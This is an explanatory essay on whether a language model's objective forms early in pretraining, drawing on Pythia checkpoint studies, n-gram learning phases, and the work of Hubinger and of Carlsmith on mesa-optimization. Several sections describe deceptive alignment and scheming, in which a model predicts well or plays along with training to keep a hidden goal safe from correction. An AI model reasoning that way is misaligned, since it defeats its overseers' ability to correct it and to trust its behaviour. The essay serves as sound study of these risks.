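# Whether a language model's objective is fixed early in pretraining

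## Predictors, objectives and path dependence

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. In shorter stages afterwards, it learns to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. A model that has only been pretrained is a predictor.

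People who work on AI safety care about predictors because every later stage of training starts from one. If a predictor already aims at something, instruction training begins with a network that has that aim. One argument holds that any such aim forms very early, when the network has learned word frequencies and stock phrases but little about the world, and that the aim will therefore concern prediction rather than how the world turns out. Judging this argument requires some machine learning vocabulary and some care about what it means for a network to aim at anything.

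### Learning to predict text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the task with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Nobody has to supply the correct answer, because the training text contains it: whichever word the writer put next is the right one. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

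$$L_t = -\ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_t$ are the tokens so far and $w_{t+1}$ is the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.82 if $w_{t+1}$ is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". It would be 0 if the network gave the right token a probability of 1. The training procedure averages the loss over a batch of text. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and the process repeats with the next batch.

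This rule favours accurate probabilities over overconfident ones. Suppose that in the training text the four words follow the phrase 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.21, the lowest possible. A model that puts 0.97 on "all" and 0.01 on each of the others has an average loss of 2.59, even though "all" is the best single guess. Some loss remains however good the model becomes, because writers are not fully predictable.

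The training procedure also feeds in the true next word at each position, whatever the model predicted, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. A prediction therefore affects only the loss and, through the loss, the weights.

### Watching a predictor learn

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Much of the research on how predictors learn uses the checkpoints of *Pythia* (2023), a family of openly released predictors of different sizes. All were trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can identify exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each and leaves 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step. The closely spaced early checkpoints help researchers study what a model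 learns at the very start of training.

A result from a single training run could be due to chance. A number called the seed sets a run's random choices, chiefly its starting weights and the order of its training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia sizes with nine new seeds each, giving ten runs per size that differ only in the seed. Differences among the ten runs therefore come from chance, and what they share probably comes from the data and the method.

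The simplest thing a predictor can learn is n-gram statistics, which record how often each sequence of n words or tokens occurs. A unigram is one word or token, and a bigram is two. The bigram probability of "all" after "for" is the number of times "for all" occurs divided by the number of times "for" occurs, without regard to grammar or meaning. If a text contains "for" a thousand times and "for all" thirty times, that probability is 0.03.

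*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the word probabilities of 1,418 model instances, most of them checkpoints from different points in training, with n-gram probabilities for n from one to five. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The n that best matched those predictions increased during training. These results describe the models' outputs and don't show that the models store n-gram counts internally.

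Researchers study what a network contains by looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable computation. Some are simple. Michaelov and colleagues cite work that found bigram circuits, which predict the next token from the current token alone, in the Pythia models. An induction head is more complex. It is part of the attention mechanism, which lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Plimsworth" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Plimsworth", even if that name never appeared in the training text. In the PolyPythias runs, models begin to give non-random answers to test questions at around step 1,000, and van der Wal and colleagues say this matches the point at which earlier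 work saw induction heads form.

Predicting other text well takes knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is", which takes some arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", which takes some literary history. A world model is a network's internal representation of the things and processes that the text is about. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare the training text to a camera feed. People write down some of what happens, and others collect and filter the writing, so a strong predictor would have to represent both the world and the process that turns events into training text. The comparison fits strong predictors better than weak ones, since a network that has learned only bigrams has almost no world model.

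### The loss and the objective

The cross-entropy loss is part of the training procedure. Developers choose it, gradient descent lowers it, and once training stops it plays no further part in what the model does. Here, a model's objective means what the model's own computation is directed at, if anything.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which training optimizes, from the mesa-objective, which a trained network may itself optimize. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because a person designed it to keep water in the bottle and nothing inside it searches for ways to do so. Whether a network is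 an optimizer depends on its internal workings. A low loss does not show that it is one, because a network can reach a low loss without representing such a criterion. The question of whether a language model's objective is fixed early in pretraining therefore applies only if the model has an objective.

A model's objective, if it has one, need not match the loss. The same paper imagines an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent trying to reach the door and one trying to reach something red would score the same in these mazes. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, they would go to different places.

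A predictor could have at least three kinds of objective. A prediction goal is to predict the next token accurately. A proxy goal correlates with low training loss but is not the same thing, and the usual example is producing grammatical text. An outcome goal concerns how the world turns out. A pretrained model might also have no objective. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues list nine things that such a model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, which would have none.

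In the sentence "The dogs behind the fence are barking", bigram counts wrongly favor "is" after "fence", since "fence is" is surely more common than "fence are". A model with a prediction goal and a model with the proxy goal of grammatical text both put most of their probability on "are". The first works out how writers would continue, and the second matches the verb to its plural subject.

The model with an outcome goal also predicts "are", but it needs more steps of reasoning to do so. Suppose its objective is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, the stock example in this literature. It would also need situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model, in training or in use. It could then work out that gradient descent changes networks that predict badly, that such a change might remove its objective, and that fewer paperclips would result. It would therefore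 predict well as a means to making paperclips. Safety researchers call this pattern deceptive alignment. If each of the three models gives "are" a probability of 0.97, each has a loss of 0.03 at that word, so the loss can't be used to tell why a model made the prediction.

Other sentences do separate the grammar goal from the prediction goal. After "The square root of 4 is", "three" is as grammatical as "two", so a model that aimed only at grammar would have a higher loss on such sentences than one that aimed at prediction, and gradient descent could reduce that loss. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think proxy goals are plausible early in a large model's training, and expect further training to close the gap between those goals and prediction.

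There may be no set of sentences that similarly distinguishes a model with an outcome goal, such as making paperclips, from one that only aims to predict. Under teacher forcing, the paperclip model cannot influence the text it reads, so during pretraining its predictions can affect the world only through its weights, and predicting accurately on any text protects those weights. According to the 2023 paper, a model with a goal unrelated to prediction either loses accuracy by pursuing that goal or predicts well in order to get through training. The second possibility makes low loss on a vast corpus weaker evidence about objectives than it looks. But it requires, among other things, a world model and situational awareness, which a network lacks a few hundred steps into pretraining.

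A prediction goal in the strict sense covers only the current token. A model might instead aim at predictive accuracy over the long run, and it could then make a poor prediction now if that made later text easier to predict. Although this borderline objective involves prediction, it belongs with the outcome goals because it concerns how the future goes.

### Path dependence

Which of these objectives a network acquires may depend on the course of its training. Path dependence is how much the final model depends on the course and order of its training. Small early differences can lead to quite different final models when path dependence is high, but similar training runs arrive at essentially the same model despite such differences when it is low.

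Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, treated high and low path dependence as two separate worlds for the sake of argument, and leaned slightly towards low. He also granted that there is a continuum between them, and that a case could fall outside both, since every run might follow the same course while its early stages still predict the outcome. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an online post that tries to define the term, accordingly separates how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one from how well one run predicts another. It leaves open whether one tends to be high when the other is low.

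The PolyPythias runs show how the two can be measured. van der Wal and colleagues gave many checkpoints multiple-choice science questions and scored agreement between their answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Runs with different seeds agreed most at around step 1,000, at about 0.7, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, although their accuracy was nearly the same. Agreement between a run's earlier answers and its own final ones reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then rose until the end of training. So a good part of the final behaviour was in place within the first hundredth of the run, but a good part developed later. The models are small, and answers to science questions are weak evidence about a model's objective.

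Whether an objective is fixed early depends on how it changes over training, so comparing different seeds isn't enough. Every predictor might form the same objective early and keep it, and then changing the seed would make no difference even though the objective was settled at the start. Or an early objective might last only until training replaces it with something better. Does the order in which a predictor learns things decide which objective it ends up with?

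## The argument that a predictor's objective is fixed early

A network that has learned only which words tend to follow which, such as "holder" after "paperclip", cannot aim at making more paperclips because it does not represent paperclips, factories or quantities that could increase. If a predictor formed its objective at that stage and kept it, the objective would have to be about text.

Most parts of this argument come from writing on deceptive alignment, often from works that argue for something else. The version below is a reconstruction, and none of its sources states all four premises.

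1. Order: a network in pretraining learns simple statistics, such as word frequencies and bigrams, before it learns a world model.
2. Timing: if the network forms an objective during pretraining, it does so in that early period.
3. Prerequisite: a network needs a world model before it can have an outcome goal.
4. Persistence: an objective that forms in the early period lasts through the rest of training.

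Suppose all four premises are true. Early in pretraining the network has no world model, so it has no goal about how the world turns out. Any objective it forms then is of some other kind, and it keeps that objective without forming a new one later. At the end of pretraining, the model therefore has either no objective or one that isn't about how the world turns out.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the premises are equally compatible with a prediction goal and a proxy goal such as producing grammatical text. The timing premise is also stronger than it looks, since it rules out new objectives for nearly all of pretraining, including the period when the network learns most of what it knows about the world.

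### Evidence that would bear on each premise

Researchers can test the order premise on checkpoints. It would be supported if early checkpoints predict much as a table of bigram counts would and fail where a prediction depends on a fact, while later checkpoints get the facts right. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found that longer n-grams match a model's predictions better as training goes on, which fits this pattern, although the finding concerns only outputs. Finding representations of places, dates or people's beliefs in a network that was still learning bigrams would seriously weaken the premise. Some overlap is compatible with it, as long as the network lacks a usable world model while its objective is forming.

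The claim about timing is much harder to test. Strong support would require finding a criterion inside an early checkpoint by which the network selects its outputs, and finding no new criterion in any later checkpoint. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment*, Hubinger said that nobody knew how to extract a proxy or a world model from a network, though researchers had found a gold-coin detector inside a game-playing agent and seen that it fed into the agent's actions. Evidence against the claim is easier to picture. If the machinery for searching over options appears only in later checkpoints, no objective in the strict sense formed early. The early period is also short. If the PolyPythias models' first non-random answers mark their first useful knowledge of the world, an early objective would have to form in the first hundredth of the run.

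The claim that an optimizer needs a world model is close to true by definition. An optimizer in the strict sense searches using an internal criterion, and a criterion about paperclips has to represent paperclips. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of the room, but it isn't an optimizer in this sense because it doesn't search for anything. The definition doesn't settle how good the world model has to be. If a crude one is enough, the safe period ends sooner.

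Researchers can test whether early learning persists by changing what a network learns early, training it normally from then on, and comparing the result with an unaltered run. A lasting difference would support the premise, but it would be weakened if the difference faded or if later circuits replaced the early ones. Such experiments measure skills and features, so a conclusion about objectives requires a further inference.

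### Hubinger's three paths

In his talk, Hubinger assumes a training process so varied that a model can only do well if it fully understands what its developers want. His running example is an agent trained to collect a gold coin in a video game. In one experiment, the coin always sat at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin would have exposed the mistake. Hubinger asks which kinds of model could still come out of training that had exposed all such mistakes.

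He compares three kinds of model. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal itself as its objective. A corrigibly aligned model has an objective that refers to that goal, roughly "whatever the developers want", and works out the details from its world model. A deceptively aligned model, like the paperclip maximizer, has a different objective and only acts as if it shared the developers' goal. All three behave identically in training.

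On every path, a network first picks up proxies, which are rules of thumb like "go right", and some knowledge of the world. On the path to internal alignment, gradient descent perfects the proxies before the network learns that it is in training. By the time the network could represent a deceptive strategy, that strategy would not improve performance, so gradient descent doesn't push the weights towards it. This path comes closest to the early-fixing argument, because the objective is complete before the network knows enough to deceive.

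Hubinger thinks a network is very unlikely to learn a perfect proxy for a complex goal while it still knows nothing of its training. Improving a proxy brings diminishing returns. If the coin is nearly always on the right, for example, an agent gains little from aiming at the coin instead of the edge of the screen. Improving knowledge of the world also brings diminishing returns, so he expects gradient descent to improve both together. If one improves faster, he expects it to be world knowledge, because on hard tasks it is easy to find a proxy that correlates with the goal but difficult to understand the world well enough to solve the problem. He points out that developers use far more computing power on pretraining, which he regards as mostly world modelling, than on the later fine-tuning, which mostly improves proxies.

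On the corrigible path, proxies and knowledge improve together until the world model contains a better account of the goal than the proxies do. Gradient descent then builds a circuit that uses the world model to select actions, and this circuit outperforms the old proxies and gradually displaces them. The difficulty is specifying which part of the world model the circuit should use. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but one that hatches among people follows a person. Learning more about ducks won't help if its objective is still to follow the first thing it saw. Hubinger expects the circuit to need a long series of corrections before it points to the right goal.

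The deceptive path also starts with a model that has good knowledge and poor proxies, but here gradient descent keeps the proxies and makes them long-term. An agent that aimed to collect coins in the current game now aims to collect them indefinitely. If it understands training, its best plan is to do exactly what the developers want for now and collect coins later. Hubinger considers making the proxies long-term a short, simple change that improves performance immediately, and he expects gradient descent to take this path when the goal is complex.

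His account also comes closest to the persistence premise here. Once an agent is playing along, it performs equally well whether its objective is coins, stamps or paperclips, so gradient descent no longer pushes the objective to change, except through regularization, a general pressure on the weights. A proxy from early training therefore survives to the end as an outcome goal, protected by the agent's world knowledge, situational awareness and long-term aims. A network has none of these in its first few hundred steps, so a harmless objective would need another mechanism to persist. The internal path offers one, because gradient descent has nothing to correct in an objective that already produces the best possible performance. On that path, though, the objective lasts because it is accurate, regardless of when it formed.

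### Why prediction might be an exception

Hubinger is pessimistic only about complex goals. He thinks a network might learn a very simple goal, such as predicting the world, perfectly and without much trouble, which would make the internal path possible. Asked about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, he answered that it seemed to be doing only world modelling. He guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining would have the same result in later language models, and added that prediction can still be quite complex.

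In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues turn this exception into an argument about complexity. Hubinger's case for deceptive alignment requires the developers' goal to be more complex than an arbitrary long-term goal. If the path of training matters, proxies have to lag behind world knowledge, which they do because the developers' goal is hard to learn. If the path doesn't matter and training favours simple networks, a goal like "paperclips for ever" has to be simpler than the developers' goal. In both cases the relevant complexity is what remains to be specified once the network has a good world model. That is a great deal for a goal like satisfying human preferences but almost nothing for prediction, since nearly all the difficulty of guessing the next word lies in knowing the world, and "minimise the error" takes little to specify.

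The paper's camera comparison raises a complication, because a predictor also needs a rule for what its camera will show, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022." Many rules fit the same training text and give different predictions only in new situations, and picking one adds to the complexity of the goal. A deceptive model could skip this, because it can work out at each moment which prediction will serve it best, but it does need some way of measuring its own objective, such as a count of paperclips. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether the camera rule or this measure is simpler to specify, which the paper leaves open. It suggests collecting training text in as straightforward a way as possible.

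The complexity argument compares finished networks, so it doesn't require an objective to form early. It works best if the course of training doesn't matter. Someone could accept the argument and conclude that predictors end up with a prediction goal, but reject the claims that this goal forms early and that it persists.

The rest of the paper's argument also concerns capable models. Hubinger and colleagues set aside some internal structures that they think would not scale to a model that performs at human level or above across many tasks. They exclude a loose collection of heuristics because predicting people, who pursue aims, should itself take some optimization. They exclude a model that tracks only token transitions, or only one author at a time, because what an author writes depends on the world around them. They also exclude an agent that aims at grammatical text because they don't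 expect its proxy goal to outlast further training, which counts against the claim that an early objective persists.

Hubinger and colleagues give two further reasons why pretraining makes deception less likely. Situational awareness barely improves next-token prediction, so a predictor may go without it for a long time. The loss also doesn't reward a model for sacrificing accuracy now to gain something later, and gradient descent would have to add long-term aims as an extra step. They still expect the safe period to end eventually, because a model that knows what it is could better predict papers about machine learning, the behaviour of other AI systems, the way its training text was filtered, and any of its own outputs that appear in that text. On their account, late situational awareness only delays the risk of deception, which is a weaker conclusion than that of the early-fixing argument.

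### An argument from the order of four properties

Another argument against deceptive alignment is that a deceptive model would need several properties together: goal-directed behaviour, an objective that extends beyond the current stretch of training, an understanding of what the training rewards, and situational awareness. According to this argument, long-term aims and situational awareness are unlikely to develop in pretraining, because neither is useful for deception without the other.

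A toy formula makes the reasoning easier to follow. Let $a$ be a model's degree of situational awareness, from 0 to 1. Let $h$ be how far ahead its objective reaches, and let $T$ be the time left until training ends. Suppose that playing along improves the model's training performance by

$$G(a, h) = a \cdot \max(0,\ h - T)$$

While $h$ is smaller than $T$, the gain $G$ is zero and stays zero after any small change to $a$ or $h$. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, and deception contributes nothing to that slope here. A slightly larger $h$ might even hurt, because the model would begin to trade current accuracy for something later without looking far enough ahead to have a reason to deceive. If awareness has grown for other reasons, as Hubinger and colleagues expect it eventually will, the gain begins as soon as something pushes $h$ past $T$. Nothing in pretraining obviously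 does this, but later training on tasks that last for days might.

According to the argument, the remaining two properties matter for that later training. A pretrained model already has concepts such as following instructions and being honest. If it becomes goal-directed only afterwards, gradient descent can direct it at one of these concepts, which is simpler than building and maintaining a separate proxy. The danger arises when a model forms a proxy objective first and later comes to understand what the training rewards.

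In the early-fixing argument, an objective that forms before the network understands much is a source of safety, but in the ordering argument it is the source of the danger. Both can be right only if the early objective is one that a network can get right with hardly any understanding, and prediction is the obvious candidate. Even then, the ordering argument relies on early objectives being easy to change, so that a prediction goal would start to shift as soon as later training rewarded something else.

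One objection is that a partial understanding may not be enough to give the network the right objective. Early in training, a network has at best a crude concept of what the training rewards. If it forms its objective around that concept and the objective stays fixed, it could later learn the precise concept and still pursue the crude one. For a predictor, the crude concept might be "text that reads like ordinary writing" and the precise one "what this particular writer wrote next".

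The network has only one concept, so its own version can't compete with the correct one. When the crude concept leads to a bad prediction, gradient descent improves the concept, and the objective improves with it. A network that aimed at ordinary-looking writing would correct the grammar in a transcript of a toddler's speech, which would increase its loss every time.

Whether the objective is fixed early depends on how the network stores it. If the objective refers to the network's current best concept of likely text, as on Hubinger's corrigible path, it will improve as the concept does. A separate, frozen copy of the early concept would not improve, but the loss would still penalise it wherever it differed from the current one. Pretraining text is varied enough that this should keep happening to a crude concept. So the parts of the objective that survive are those the loss does not penalise,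 and when they formed hardly matters.

Another objection is that a network could accurately represent what its training rewards, as a fact about the world, while selecting its outputs by a quite different criterion. People, similarly, form aims as small children, and learning later how the brain's reward system works rarely leads them to reorganise their lives around stimulating it. This is only weak evidence that early aims persist, because nobody knows whether human values develop by anything like gradient descent, and the brain has no single loss comparable to next-token prediction.

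### Carlsmith on the path that training takes

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines how likely advanced AI systems are to become deceptively aligned in order to gain power, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human-level model that developers train with today's basic methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He also asks whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a network step by step. This is a more specific question than whether two training runs agree, because every run might end at the same model even if gradient descent would have ended at a different one if it could have jumped there directly.

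Evolution suggests how an objective could be fixed early. Animals don't have wheels, perhaps because no series of small, useful changes leads to one. Carlsmith cites opposing work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, which suggests that, at least in some settings, gradient descent behaves roughly as if it drew random networks from the starting distribution until one performed well enough. If that held for large predictors, early training would not affect the final objective. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence and guesses that the training path does matter.

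Carlsmith thinks scheming is more likely if a goal formed early in training can last. He expects schemers to lose a direct comparison of finished models, because they spend effort on extra reasoning about when to play along, so the most likely way to get one is for gradient descent to come across a suitable goal early and become stuck with it. The early-fixing argument also holds that something formed early can last, but it differs from Carlsmith's view on what that is likely to be.

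Carlsmith's report describes two ways this could happen. In one, a model develops an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to deception, and the goal happens to go along with good performance. Once the model becomes situationally aware, the goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. If the goal develops before that awareness, the model pursues it openly for a time, which hurts its performance, so training can remove the goal. Carlsmith considers the appearance of such a goal one of the weaker parts of this account. He also warns that the period of open pursuit may be short in later training, because a capable pretrained model already has most of the general knowledge that awareness requires. During pretraining itself, the period could be very long, and training would penalize every prediction that the goal distorted.

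In the other story, the model reaches situational awareness with a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward, and gradient descent moves it to the nearest goal that earns the maximum. Very many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is probably close by. Carlsmith compares this to a man who has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of his house, so the nearest is probably Chinese. But Hubinger's agent goes from wanting coins now to wanting coins forever in a single change, whereas gradient descent would need a series of tiny changes that each improved performance. Carlsmith doubts that such a series exists in many cases, which is the same problem as the flat region of the toy formula. He doesn't rule it out, since a network with a vast number of weights may offer routes that are hard to imagine. He also notes that training up to that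 moment will have brought the model close to the goal that is actually rewarded, so the nearest goal that earns the maximum may well be harmless.

Carlsmith's report offers another consideration, which is the best support for persistence. A trained network may be a tangle of heuristics, habits of attention and impulses, all shaped by the same short-term task, with no separate component that holds its goal. Turning such a network towards long-term power would be harder than changing one component, because it would mean changing the network in many places and perhaps building new machinery for planning. Carlsmith has training on rewarded tasks in mind, but the reasoning carries over to a predictor, in which every heuristic exists because it helped predict the next token. A short-term direction could therefore last because so much of the network depends on it, without any deception. This is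 also a problem for the argument that the objective is fixed early, because such a tangle is barely an objective in the strict sense.

Carlsmith also reports a suggestion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that extra reasoning and stored information are a greater burden on a weak network, because it has fewer useful structures to spare. A long-term plan to play along with training would therefore take up a larger share of a young network's capacity than of a mature one's. So even a network with a rudimentary world model might be poorly suited to an outcome goal early on.

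### Where the conclusion outruns the premises

A predictor's objective need not match its loss, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people want children, status and pleasure. For most of human history, nobody even had the concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith stresses that a situationally aware model, unlike early humans, could represent the goal of its own training. But a network in its first few hundred steps is more like early humans. It has no concept of a loss or of a prediction, so if it aims at anything, it most likely aims at proxies. A true prediction goal becomes more plausible later, once the network has those concepts. This is a problem for supporters of the early-fixing argument, who most want the objective to be prediction, because the earlier an objective forms, the less likely it is to be prediction.

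The argument also depends on what "objective" means. In the strict sense, an objective requires search, and a network that has learned little beyond bigrams shows no sign of searching. In that sense, the network is too simple to have a prediction goal, just as it is too simple to have an outcome goal, so the premise that a prediction goal forms early fails. In a looser sense, a network "aims" at prediction if its habits reliably produce accurate probabilities. Such habits form almost at once, so the premise is easy to believe, but they don't prevent a criterion about the world from developing later and using them. The argument needs a sense of "objective" in which an early network can have one and having one prevents it from acquiring another. None of the works discussed above provides such a sense.

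Even if a prediction goal formed early and lasted, a predictor would still acquire abilities that could serve other goals. People plan, so a network that predicts what they write has to model their planning. To continue an email from a manager who is trying to win a contract, it helps to evaluate which of the manager's options are likely to work. The manager's aim comes from the text, and the network's own objective, if it has one, is still to predict. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect capable predictors to contain machinery for long-term optimization, and they think gradient descent could relatively easily repurpose that machinery to control the model's own behaviour. They consider this especially likely under reinforcement learning, which may require a model to play only one helpful character and so leave much of its general prediction machinery unused. All four premises could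 therefore hold throughout pretraining, and later training could still give the model an outcome goal, built from parts that it had developed in order to predict.

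## Learning word frequencies first, then longer word sequences

On the order premise, a model learns word frequencies and bigrams before a world model. A source that emits only two tokens, A and B, shows how much each kind of statistic helps a predictor. After an A, the next token is B with probability 0.1, and after a B, it is A with probability 0.3. Otherwise the token repeats. The output has long runs of A with shorter runs of B between them. Over a long stretch, the source switches from A to B as often as it switches back, so if $a$ is the share of As, then $0.1a = 0.3(1-a)$ and $a = 0.75$.

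The table gives the average loss of three predictors that use different amounts of information about this source. Losses are in bits, using base-2 rather than natural logarithms, so guessing evenly between two tokens gives a loss of exactly one bit.

| What the predictor knows | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Loss per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
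| How common each token is | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| How likely each token is after the previous one | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The last two losses come from these sums:

$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 = 0.81$$

$$0.75 \times 0.47 + 0.25 \times 0.88 = 0.57$$

In the second sum, 0.47 is the average loss after an A and 0.88 the average loss after a B, for a predictor that uses pair frequencies. A predictor that uses only letter frequencies still gives A a probability of 0.75 after a B, when the true figure is 0.3. Its average loss after a B is 1.52 bits, which is worse than guessing evenly, but its overall loss is better because As are three times as common as Bs.

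This arithmetic doesn't require a network to learn the frequencies first. The pair probabilities imply the frequencies, so a network could learn the pairs directly. Researchers can test whether real predictors do so because the two kinds of knowledge lead to such different predictions after a B.

### From single words to five-word sequences

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 124 million parameters (its adjustable weights) five times on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. They then had the checkpoints continue short pieces of text, using a setting that favours the likeliest tokens and so exaggerates repetition. Given "This is", the untrained network produced random words such as "liqueur" and "Jakarta". After 100 steps it produced a row of commas, and 99.8% of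 the tokens across all the continuations at that step were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 the model could write "This is a great way to make a difference in your life", and at the final step, one million, it wrote a plausible advertisement for a house in North Vancouver.

They also measured the models' loss on a million tokens of unseen text and compared it, token by token, with the loss of n-gram tables built from the training text. The models came closest to the unigram table at around step 1,000, then to the bigram table, and then to the tables for three, four and five tokens. Word frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in when a model learned to predict a token, counting a token as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value.

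All five runs used the same design and the same body of text, so the pattern could have been specific to them. Michaelov and colleagues looked for it in 1,418 model instances, which include the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the PolyPythias reruns. They added eight GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained on OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages. To compare architectures, they also trained six seeds each of a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on OpenWebText, using the same text at the same steps for all three. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens directly, while Mamba and RWKV compress them into a running state.

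Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on 77,999 words, each preceded by at least four words and drawn from a web sentence that appears in neither training corpus. For every checkpoint, they correlated the log-probability that the model gave each test word with the word's n-gram log-probability, for n from one to five. They counted the n-grams in the text on which that model had trained. If a five-word sequence never occurred there, they took the probability from the four-word sequence and multiplied it by 0.4, and so on down to single words.

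In every group of models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, then with longer sequences. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

These correlations overlap, because common sequences tend to consist of common words. A model that tracked only frequency would also show some correlation with five-word sequences. Michaelov and colleagues therefore ran a linear regression at each checkpoint, which estimates the weight of each influence while holding the others constant:

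$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_1 + \beta_5 \log p_5 + \beta_s\, s$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's unigram probability, $p_5$ is its five-word probability, and $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the words before it. To compute $s$, they compared the test word's vector with the average vector of the preceding words. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, so "pilot" would score high in a sentence about aeroplanes. They put all the variables on the same scale so that the weights $\beta$ are comparable.

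The weights changed in three phases. In phase 1, the unigram and similarity weights rose together, the unigram weight sharply from about zero, while the five-word weight dipped slightly below zero. In phase 2, the unigram weight fell as the five-word weight rose sharply. In phase 3, the changes slowed and the weights began to settle. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases in fewer steps than smaller ones, but of the two GPT-2 sizes, the larger took more steps.

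At the peak of the unigram weight, the three variables together accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variation in the model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. At that point a network behaves much like a frequency table that slightly favours words that suit the topic. The share then fell quickly and levelled off. Apart from the very first steps (up to step 128 for the smallest model and step 32 for most others), it stayed at or above half for every model. Test words held out of the regression gave almost the same figures. So did n-gram counts from a corpus other than the model's training corpus, which suggests that the models had learned general regularities of English more than quirks of their own training text.

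The fit declined most for the largest Pythia models in phase 3, when they were already doing better than smaller models on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had come to rely on more complex cues. In a conference poster on the same work, they add that scores on the tests, which include science questions, mostly rise after a model has learned the five-word statistics. This is their most direct evidence on the order premise, because science questions are a rough measure of knowledge and their other results concern only word statistics.

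### How models move away from the early statistics

If a network passes through a frequency stage and leaves it, it should get worse at some things as it improves overall. In the two-token example, suppose someone produces new text by drawing each token independently, A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The frequencies are unchanged, but each token no longer helps predict the next. A predictor that uses only the frequencies has a loss of 0.81 bits on this text. One that has learned the original pairs predicts longer runs than the text contains, and its loss is 1.07 bits, worse than the 1.00 bits from guessing evenly. So as a network learned first the frequencies and then the pairs, its loss on the new text would fall from 1.00 to 0.81 and then rise to 1.07.

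Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, ran this kind of test on the Pythia models. They counted the unigrams and bigrams in the Pythia training text, generated 2,049-token sequences from the counts alone, and measured each checkpoint's loss on the sequences. Loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. Loss on the unigram text reached its low point earlier, and that low point was higher than for the bigram text. A Pythia model therefore most resembles a simple table of counts within the first 0.2% of pretraining. Loss showed no comparable rise on text generated from three-token or four-token counts, though the three-token loss levelled off at about the same time.

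Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it, rather than to a return to the simple statistics. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model had the same loss at the start of a sequence as at the end. Later its loss declined along the sequence, so it was using the earlier text to identify what kind of text it was processing. This happened to some extent for unigram text by step 1,000 and for bigram text after step 8,000. They describe the evidence as correlational. The explanation fits the results for the smallest models, whose loss on the generated text rose again late in training.

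Michaelov and colleagues found that, on ordinary sentences, larger models moved further from unigram statistics than smaller ones. Belrose and colleagues, who tested models on text built from counts, speculate that larger models are better at retaining those statistics. They could both be right, because a large model might keep the ability to predict from simple statistics and use it only when it suits the text.

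The same change raises the loss on some tokens. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the four tokens before them and that the models seemed to learn unusually early. For 89% of these, the loss was lowest during the first 1,000 steps and later rose substantially. Early in training, a model gives a common word a fair probability even where it barely fits. Once the model has learned what usually comes next, it gives the word a lower probability in those places, so the loss is higher on the rare occasions when the word does appear there.

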